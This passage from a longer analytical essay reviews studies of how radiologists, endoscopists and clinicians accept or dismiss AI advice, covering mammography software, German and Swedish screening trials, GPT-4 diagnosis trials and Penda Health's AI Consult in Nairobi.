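Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses "susceptible" and conclude that susceptibility varies widely from person to person. The evidence for this is weak because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of accepting any wrong diagnosis, 25% would accept both and 25% would reject both. In the study, 28% accepted both and 28% rejected both, so chance could account for most of the spread.

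In Agarwal's experiment, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the AI, but roughly half would have improved by luck alone if the AI made no difference. The estimated weights, b and d, are better evidence of real variation because they still differed between radiologists after the researchers adjusted for chance.

Radiologists differ more from one another in daily practice. In the pulmonary embolism study, some radiologists rejected half of the clots that the tool flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the tool. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also found that moderate users of the tool agreed with it more often than light or heavy users did. Light users may rely on their own reading, while heavy users may examine the tool's findings closely enough to reject some. These patterns do not show which radiologists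 used the tool well, because agreeing with it does not make a reading accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a further analysis of their data by Yu and others, which found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI. A hospital therefore cannot rely on either to decide who should use it. Martin's *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) found a more promising predictor. Radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI, plausibly because knowing how often they are wrong helps them judge when to defer to it. If the result holds up, showing radiologists their own accuracy record might help them more than showing them the AI's.

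### When readers could not see why the tool disagreed

A radiologist cannot see from an AI's probability which part of the image produced it, so she cannot easily tell whether the AI reacted to a shadow she has already considered or to something she missed. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed how radiologists dealt with this problem in three departments of a large American hospital. One department used AI to look for lung cancer, another to look for breast cancer, and the third to estimate children's bone age.

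In all three, the tools' results often contradicted the radiologist's first judgement without explanation. Radiologists put much of their effort into reducing uncertainty before they commit to a diagnosis, and the unexplained disagreements increased it. A radiologist who disagreed with a colleague could have asked what the colleague had seen, and one of them might have changed their mind.

The breast and bone-age radiologists regularly ignored the tool's result or accepted it without much reflection. Both responses save time, but the radiologist does not combine the tool's result with their own knowledge.

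Only the lung-cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results in their final judgements. Before deciding, they worked out how the tool's result related to what they already knew about the case and tried to reconcile the two, sometimes changing their first opinion. Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices". The ideal reader does the same in her second step, when she asks what the AI's prediction adds to what she has already seen.

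The practice took a lot of time from people who were already overstretched, which may be why the other departments did without it. The three groups also had different tools and different diagnoses to make, so their habits may not fully explain the contrast. Observing how radiologists reach a decision also cannot establish that the lung-cancer group made fewer mistakes. A hospital could test this by teaching interrogation to a random half of its radiologists and having an independent panel check the cases in which radiologists and the AI disagreed.

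## AI marks in breast screening

The chest X-ray experiment had to rely on a panel's opinion to decide which readings were correct. Breast screening usually allows a firmer check. If a radiologist recalls a woman because of her mammogram, a biopsy can establish whether she has cancer. If the radiologist clears her, a missed cancer may appear within a year or two. Researchers have used such cases to study how radiologists, in the same task, both ignore correct computer marks on cancers they have overlooked and accept wrong suggestions.

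A screening mammogram normally consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, and fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer.

### Correct marks that radiologists ignored

In 1998, American regulators first approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms. By 2016, more than 92% of American facilities with digital mammography had it, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* Radiologists had to read the images before looking at the marks.

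*Clinically missed cancer* (Nishikawa, Schmidt and colleagues, 2012) tested whether radiologists recognise software's correct marks. Eight radiologists read 300 old film mammograms with and without the marks. In 66 of these cases, the original radiologist had missed a cancer that was visible in hindsight. Health Imaging's *AJR* reports that the marks raised the readers' sensitivity from 55% to 61% and the average number of women they recalled from 76 to 86. The software correctly marked about 13 cancers that the average reader had overlooked. The reader accepted 3.75 of these marks and ignored 9.25, or 71%.

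The software also put about 0.6 false marks on each image. With four images per woman, that makes roughly 720 false marks in the whole set. By comparison, a typical reader overlooked 31 cancers, and the software marked about 13 of them (42%). The ratio of false to useful marks is much worse in ordinary screening. If radiologists overlooked two visible cancers per 1,000 women (an invented figure) and the software marked 42% of them, radiologists would see 2,400 false marks and less than one useful mark per 1,000 women. If they accepted 29% of the useful marks, as in the study, they would have to read about 4,100 mammograms for each extra cancer found. Nishikawa and colleagues similarly estimate that a radiologist may need to read several thousand mammograms to discover that the software is useful.

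A radiologist who ignored all these marks would therefore be right more than 999 times in 1,000. But a second look takes only seconds, so the low odds of cancer don't justify skipping it. The readers may have looked again and judged the marked spots harmless, rather than carelessly ignoring them. Another radiologist had already missed these difficult cancers in clinical practice.

False marks can also lead radiologists to recall healthy women. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested software that marked 82% of the cancer-free cases. All 19 radiologists recalled more women when they used it. Together they recognised cancer in 58 more readings and recalled healthy women in 118 more.

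Radiologists can reject nearly all the software's marks and still benefit from it. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* cites a study in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of marks, yet the number of cancers found rose by 19.5%. A much larger study, of 1.6 million film mammograms, found that the software lowered specificity without improving detection, according to Radiology Today. Nishikawa told the magazine that the software is hard to evaluate in practice because missed cancers are rare. He has a point, because one extra cancer per 4,100 mammograms would raise the number found by only about 5%, which even a large study could miss. But a gain that small would also do little to justify the increase in false alarms.

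### Wrong suggestions that radiologists followed

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues studied how radiologists respond to incorrect AI suggestions. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

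| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 11 inexperienced radiologists had been reading mammograms for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They were the most easily swayed when the suggested category was too high, a mistake that can lead to needless tests. But even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

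The middle column of the table also shows mistaken dismissals, because a radiologist who gives a wrong rating despite a correct suggestion has rejected it. All three groups did so for about one in five correct suggestions. With 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones, a very experienced radiologist would reject about five correct suggestions and make six or seven errors when the suggestion was wrong. If only two of the 40 suggestions had been wrong, a radiologist responding at the same rates would have rejected about seven correct suggestions and made about one error when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers' choice of 12 wrong suggestions therefore largely determined which error was more common.

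The deception also limits what the experiment can show. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, points out that no AI produced the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they use a real tool. A real tool's mistakes may be easier or harder to recognise than ones that researchers choose. Radiologists who had used a tool for months would also know how often it was wrong, whereas those in the experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

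The gap between the columns also does not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. Dratsch and colleagues compared readings with wrong suggestions to readings with correct ones, not to readings without any suggestion, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway. Some wrong ratings would make no difference to the patient, such as a 1 instead of a 2, since both categories mean that nothing suspicious is present.

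Dratsch told RSNA that automation bias might decrease if the system showed the probability of each result, if users learned how it reaches them and if they felt accountable for their decisions. His experiment tested none of these. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists saw probabilities and on average became no more accurate.

### Germany's safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists could choose, for each mammogram, whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer tagged more than half of all mammograms as normal. It also had a "safety net" for mammograms that the AI rated highly suspicious. The radiologist first read these without help. If she called one normal, an alert appeared with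 the suspicious area marked, and she had to accept or reject the alert. In the German programme, a mammogram that either reader finds suspicious goes to a conference, where the two readers and a senior colleague decide whether to recall the woman.

For 260,739 of the women, at least one radiologist used the AI viewer. The table shows what happened to the mammograms in this group that the AI rated highly suspicious.

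| Stage | Mammograms |
|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| Conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Woman had cancer | 204 |

The alert appeared only when the radiologist had called the mammogram normal, so every alert was discordant. At least 9% were right, compared with roughly 2% of the discordant alerts in Copenhagen. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Of the 873 accepted alerts that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis, 536 led to no recall, so they mainly took up some of the radiologists' time.

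Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That is probably too strong, because a second radiologist also read each mammogram and could have sent some of these women to the conference.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, or 52%. Eisemann and colleagues did not establish how many of these women had cancer. They acknowledge that radiologists may have spared healthy women a recall or missed a chance to find cancer early, and they planned to examine this after two to three years of follow-up. In the AI group, about 5% of conferences ended in a cancer diagnosis. If 5% of the rejected alerts, or about 58, concerned a cancer, discussing those alerts at a conference would have been as worthwhile as discussing the average case.

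Even follow-up may not show whether each rejection was right. If a cancer appears soon after a rejected alert in the same part of the breast, the rejection was probably a mistake. If none appears, the alert may have been false, or it may have marked something that would never have harmed the woman. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and in some women never do.

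Some radiologists also avoided seeing alerts by using the AI viewer only for mammograms tagged as normal, then switching to their old software for the others. They switched because the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once for much of the study, and because conferences were easier when everyone used the same software. The AI rated another 3,140 mammograms highly suspicious in the group read without AI, and radiologists saw no alerts for these.

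After adjusting for these habits, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalling about the same number of women. Because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

The normal tags could also cause automation bias, if radiologists look less carefully at mammograms that have one. Radiologists in the AI group found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 mammograms tagged as normal, compared with 2.3 per 10,000 in the other group among mammograms that would have had the tag. Overreliance could explain the gap, but so could chance or differences between the women, as there were only 45 cancers in the two groups together. The recall rates point away from overreliance, because radiologists who deferred to the tag would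 have recalled fewer of these women, and those in the AI group recalled slightly more (1.2% compared with 1.1%).

### Disagreement with the AI in Swedish screening

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes how the trial handled disagreement. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. They could see the score from the start but were told to finish reading before they switched on the AI's marks. They were also told to recall any woman whose mammogram was in the top 1% for risk, unless the AI's finding was obviously false. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

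For scores in the top 1%, radiologists in Sweden were instructed to reject an alert only if they had a positive reason to think the AI was wrong, whereas radiologists in Germany could reject an alert simply because they remained unconvinced.

Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. They recalled almost the same number of women without cancer in each group, 772 and 765, and carried out 44% fewer readings in the AI group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's latest results, which cover interval cancers, those diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI did not substantially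 increase the rate.

Sensitivity, measured as the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, against 93 without AI). Many of the other 65 might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm, but all of them raise the sensitivity. The extra cancers did not include more of the lowest-grade in situ tumours, which is reassuring.

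The trial showed that radiologists can use AI in this way without recalling more healthy women. It compared two complete procedures, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the recall instruction, the marks or the second reading of high-risk mammograms.

In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, a radiologist acting alone could not dismiss the AI's flag. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, every mammogram above a set risk score went to a conference, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The conference could still decide against a recall, and usually did. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the conference recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared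 with 3.4% of those flagged by a radiologist.

For every 1,000 women the AI flagged, the conference therefore found about ten cancers, compared with about five for every 1,000 a radiologist flagged, although it recalled only a third as many of the women flagged by the AI. It seems to have required stronger evidence before recalling women the AI had flagged. It is unclear whether any women died as a result, because the conference may have picked out nearly all those with cancer and correctly cleared the rest. The analysis of interval cancers, which could help to settle this, was still to come when AuntMinnie reported the results.

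### Disagreements in Barrett's oesophagus

Endoscopists, who examine the gut with a camera, face a similar problem in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged videos of the condition with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. The paper reports that the endoscopists disregarded correct AI indications and reached a wrong diagnosis in nearly 16% of cases.

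That figure understates how often endoscopists rejected correct advice that contradicted them, because it is a share of all 1,034 readings, and in most of these the AI and the endoscopist agreed. The published counts make it possible to isolate the 310 readings in which one was right and the other wrong.

| | Endoscopist changed to the AI's view | Endoscopist kept the first view |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 86 | 154 |
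| **AI wrong** | 20 | 50 |

When endoscopists and the AI disagreed, the endoscopists adopted the AI's view in 36% of the cases in which it was right and 29% of the cases in which it was wrong. This difference is small enough to be due to chance, so they were little better than random at telling good advice from bad. Overruling the AI did more harm than good by Grove and Meehl's test, because the endoscopists' final diagnosis was right in 44% of the disagreements and the AI was right in 77%.

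Roser and colleagues suggest that always following the AI would have made about 16% more diagnoses correct, but their counts show a smaller gain. It would have corrected 165 wrong diagnoses and changed 55 correct ones to wrong ones, raising accuracy from 74% to 85%. About half of the videos showed cancer or precancerous changes, far more than an endoscopist would see in routine practice, so the AI's performance in a clinic could be quite different.

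In interviews, endoscopists often could not explain why they had disregarded the AI beyond saying that it "did not feel right". Roser and colleagues attribute the rejections to algorithm aversion, but automation neglect is the safer description, because survey respondents rated the AI's predictions as fairly trustworthy and none of them received the same advice from a person.

### What makes one error more common

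When most marks are false, radiologists have few correct marks to dismiss and many wrong ones to follow, but they also learn to reject nearly all marks. The older software gave radiologists thousands of false marks for each useful one, and they missed most of the useful ones. The German software interrupted radiologists with alerts for fewer than 1% of mammograms, and at least one alert in 11 was right. Radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts. The difference fits the idea that people respond more to more accurate alerts, although the German software also required an answer and the older software did not.

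The order of reading matters because a radiologist who reads first forms an opinion before the AI can influence it. Eisemann and colleagues expect this to limit automation bias. It may also make mistaken dismissals more common, since accepting the AI's mark now means admitting a mistake. The high rejection rates in the Chicago, German and Barrett's studies are consistent with that possibility. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign readers to see the same marks either before or after a first reading. The order may also affect how jurors judge a radiologist who missed a cancer.

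Less experienced readers tend to follow more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In Nishikawa's study they ignored fewer correct marks, and in Dratsch's they accepted more wrong suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans, though with only nine readers. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated only 7 of 30 scans as unremarkable, down from 19 without AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with and without AI. In the Barrett's study, experts and non-experts followed wrong advice equally often, but only four of the endoscopists were experts.

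The claim by Roser and colleagues that experts are especially averse to AI is weaker. It rests on 11 readings, five of them by experts, in which an endoscopist abandoned a correct diagnosis. Since the AI had agreed with that diagnosis, something other than resistance to its advice may have caused the change.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They judged half of the images under time pressure. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The AI may not have caused all of these changes, because people's estimates vary when they repeat a task.

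Time pressure did not make such reversals more frequent, but it made the wrong answers less accurate. Experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and less if they had more experience or had been more confident in their unaided estimates. Rosbach and colleagues describe this reliance as anchoring, or giving a number too much weight because one has seen it. But the experts gave the AI's figure slightly less weight than their own first estimate, which is not obviously too much if the AI was at least as accurate as they were.

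Time pressure probably makes clinicians favour the quicker response. A pathologist who has to enter a number can save time by staying close to the AI's. On a busy ward, it is quicker to leave an alert unanswered. In breast screening, rejecting a mark is quicker because accepting it may lead to a conference. A radiologist with a long list may therefore dismiss more correct marks, even though time pressure made pathologists follow the AI more closely.

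## Chatbot and classifier advice in trials and in Nairobi clinics

Breast-screening software marks mammograms automatically, but a chatbot gives advice only when someone asks for it. Chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can write comments on almost any case a physician describes. Because the physician decides when to ask and what to tell the chatbot, she can miss correct advice without dismissing it.

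### Physicians with GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. Raters who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored the list of possible diagnoses, the facts for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

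Access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' scores. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a median score of 76% with it and 74% without it, with an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better). GPT-4 working alone on the same cases had a median score of 92%, and the estimated difference between it and physicians working without it was 16 points (confidence interval 2 to 30). *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians spent 519 seconds on each case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

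Goh's team suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first diagnosis, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial tested none of these explanations, and only the last is a dismissal in the sense used here. To separate them, researchers would have to read the chats and check whether the right diagnosis ever appeared on the physician's screen. *From Tool to Teammate* addressed poor prompting with a custom version of GPT-4, instructed to work through a case together with the physician so that less would depend on the physician's skill at prompting.

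The scoring may also have widened the gap. A model can easily list every fact for and against a diagnosis, whereas a physician with under ten minutes per case may write down only the facts that decided her diagnosis. If so, some of the 16-point gap reflects more complete written answers rather than better reasoning.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, the same group tested how 92 physicians decided what to do for patients in five cases, using scoring that experts had agreed on in advance. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. The extra time may explain part of the gain, since people who work longer on an answer tend to include more of what earns points. The two trials also used different cases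 and scoring, so they don't establish that chatbots are more useful for treatment than for diagnosis.

Written cases suit a language model because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, picked out the relevant facts and put them into words. The physician reads the same text as the model, so she has no extra information about the patient. Nobody in these trials received treatment, so a high score shows agreement with a panel of experts, not that a patient recovered.

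### Hiding predictions that are probably wrong

Physicians in Goh's trial could do worse by ignoring good advice. Selective prediction is one proposed remedy for the opposite problem, following bad advice. The program withholds the predictions most likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to the clinician. Developers have usually evaluated it by simulation, assuming that a clinician who gets no prediction will decide as if there were no program.

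*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine American states. The clinicians read the records of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia (treated with antibiotics), heart failure (diuretics) and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (steroids). A patient may have any combination of these, so each patient required three separate decisions. The AI was a classifier, a program that estimates how likely a case is to belong to a given category. It scored each of the three conditions from 0 to 100.

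Each clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the AI nearly always made at least one wrong prediction. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the predictions. The others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or, in about one case in nine, the researchers deliberately withheld a correct one.

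| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Treated without having the condition | Had the condition but not treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| The message that the model defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions led clinicians to treat needlessly and to miss needed treatment, which is automation bias. Hiding the predictions brought needless treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left 42% of the conditions untreated, about as many as when they saw the wrong prediction and significantly more than when they worked without AI.

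The clinicians seem to have taken the message as a hint that the condition was absent, even though each had ticked a box confirming that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues offer this as one explanation for why the missing score influenced the clinicians. The other is that the conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily as the cause of the patient's illness.

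Hiding the wrong predictions instead of showing them removed 14 needless treatments per 100 patients without the condition and added one missed treatment per 100 patients with it. If the two groups are equally large, hiding is better unless a missed treatment does more than 14 times as much harm as a needless one. The estimates are imprecise, so the 14 is only a rough figure. In their main results, Jabbour and colleagues tested each AI group against the cases without AI but did not test the two AI groups against each other, so the rise in accuracy from 50% to 55% may be partly due to chance. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness could have contributed to the later errors.

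Previous experience with decision-support tools may help. When the AI deferred, missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used such a tool before and by 13 points among the rest. The experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these influences.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to hide, so a real program would do worse at picking out its own mistakes. The main results also leave out the conditions that the AI predicted correctly, which are the only ones where it could have helped.

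### A button that clinicians had to press

Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and usually works without a senior colleague to consult. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records. Clinicians had to press a button for the tool to send their visit notes to an OpenAI model and return advice.

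Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that the share of visits in which clinicians used the button to request advice rose from 4% to 47% over eight months. Clinicians gave the advice positive ratings 99.5% of the time, but they might still skip it when a case looked familiar. Skipping it saves time on colds and sprains, but a clinician who mistakes a serious illness for a familiar one won't ask for advice either. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommended finding ways to give advice without waiting for a request.

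Even clinicians who asked for advice often did not act on it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The reviewers judged that 99% of the model's responses agreed with local guidelines, yet clinicians changed nothing in response in 62% of the visits. Some of this inaction was harmless, since the reviewers had seen no safety problem in 63% of the clinicians' original notes.

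The reviewers also found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 responses (7.8%), most often for an unsuitable medicine. Clinicians adopted 25 of these fully and 42 partly, so 58% of the harmful recommendations affected the notes, compared with 38% of all responses. Agweyu and colleagues call this an asymmetric adoption of harmful and beneficial advice. The pattern is worrying, but it doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians preferred the bad advice. Good advice may more often have called for further questions and tests, whereas adding a medicine takes one line. Reviewers who have only the notes also can't always tell whether the clinician took an idea from the model or had already thought of it. In 118 visits, the advice reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's original notes, and follow-up found no patient whom the harmful recommendations had injured.

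Penda's own staff had earlier audited 100 responses and found none that were unsafe. If 7.8% of responses were harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 would be less than 1 in 1,000. The two sets of reviewers therefore probably used different standards for harm. Chance could explain the gap only if Penda's staff counted as unsafe just the 2.5% of responses that raised major concerns.

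### Green, yellow and red

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Whenever the clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescriptions, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell and means a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a problem that could endanger the patient. It interrupts the clinician with an alert that she must acknowledge, but she can then leave her decision unchanged.

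NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a yellow alert that helped detect a congenital heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought he had a cold. The alert recommended checking his heart because the heart rate in his notes was high. Njeri listened, heard a whooshing sound, and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. She told NPR that she finds the advice helpful about half the time and that the rest is rarely wrong.

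*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adjusted its alerts. At first the software checked the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change, so Penda made the check earlier. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history, which busy clinicians could not have filled without changing how they worked. Penda relaxed that rule but kept red alerts for missing vital signs. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

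### What coaching changed

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. For the other half, it recorded the software's alerts without showing them. Penda could therefore see how often a problem would have gone away without an alert.

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the software's last response on any part of the record was red. A clinician could leave a visit in red because she never saw the alert, closed it unread, or read it and disagreed. In the first weeks the share was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were having almost no effect. Penda's managers reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and tried to persuade clinicians to use them.

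Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Training sessions covered real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Managers sent each clinician in the AI group her left-in-red rate and showed her how it ranked among her colleagues', and many were surprised. Managers also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient had collected the medicines.

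The share of visits left in red fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group. The clinicians who were already most responsive came to leave almost no visits in red, while the least responsive slipped back towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that the least responsive clinicians had lost interest in the tool altogether.

The left-in-red rate is a share of all visits, so it is not an override rate. At the end of the study, about 35% of the AI group's visits began with a red response and 20% ended with one. If most of the visits that ended in red also began that way, clinicians left the problem unresolved in a little over half of the visits that began in red. The equivalent figure in the other group was about 85% rather than 100%, because some problems disappear as the clinician completes the notes.

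Coaching may not explain all of the fall. In the first month the software was often slow and did not display red alerts reliably, and Penda fixed this at about the time the coaching began. Clinicians may have started to respond partly because they could see the alerts in time.

The share of visits that began in red also fell in the AI group, from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. They may also have learned to write notes that the software was less likely to mark red. By the end, their notes had a median length of 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. But fewer of the first responses on treatment were red as well, and more detailed notes alone are less likely to explain that.

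### Fewer errors in the notes

Using the visit notes, 108 physicians rated the quality of care in a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the share of visits with a clinically important error. Its first two columns were back-calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction, March–April | Relative reduction, first month |
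|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

All four reductions in March and April were statistically significant, but the raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. They applied a demanding standard and often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, so the error rates are less certain than the difference between the groups.

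Korom and colleagues see the larger reductions in errors after the first month as evidence that coaching works. That is plausible for diagnosis and treatment, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that chance could explain both improvements, and the reduction in testing errors became slightly smaller. Only clinicians with AI Consult received the coaching and the reports on how they had responded to alerts, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the software and closer supervision. Regular feedback from a respected colleague might have prevented some of the errors without any software.

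The raters saw only the notes, so a clinician who examined a child's ears but didn't record it would look worse than one who did both. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record such things, so some of the reduction, especially in history-taking, must reflect better documentation of the same care. However, the raters also found fewer unsuitable medicines in the AI group, which better documentation is less likely to explain.

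The raters found a treatment error in 68% of visits that ended with a red response on treatment, 54% of those that ended with yellow and 34% of those that ended with green. A red response was informative, but less so than the 68% suggests, because about half of all visits had a treatment error. A green response did not reliably mean that the treatment was right. For tests, the colour was uninformative, since the error rate was about 30% for all three.

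Dealing with alerts took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 minutes in the other group, and most of the extra time came from visits where the software had responded often.

### What happened to the patients

Penda telephones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they are. In the AI group 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not take part in these calls. Patients' reactions are also an uncertain measure of the quality of their treatment. Those who received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only suitable ones (12.3%), probably because they got what they wanted.

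Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool; the software had produced several red alerts that nobody could see. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the first month, after red alerts recommended giving oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing. Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Korom and colleagues write that clinicians "ignored critical alerts in some cases", but if this clinician never saw the alerts, the death reflects a software fault rather than a clinician dismissing the alerts.

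### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI made the model that AI Consult uses, paid for the study, helped with the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI and ten for Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings make it unlikely that these interests produced the difference in errors, but they could have influenced the interpretation, including the claim that the tool would prevent errors in 29,000 visits a year. That claim assumes that every clinic would keep up the coaching.

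The paper also reports ratings by two OpenAI models, which showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The models may be more consistent raters, or they may give better ratings to the kind of note that another OpenAI model had prompted clinicians to write. Korom and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility.

In its own account of the partnership, OpenAI blames slow progress in healthcare on a gap between what models can do and how people use them. Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the findings had changed the standard of care he expected there, and that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this." The study did not have evidence that patients recovered better, and neither statement depends on such evidence.

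### The randomised trial

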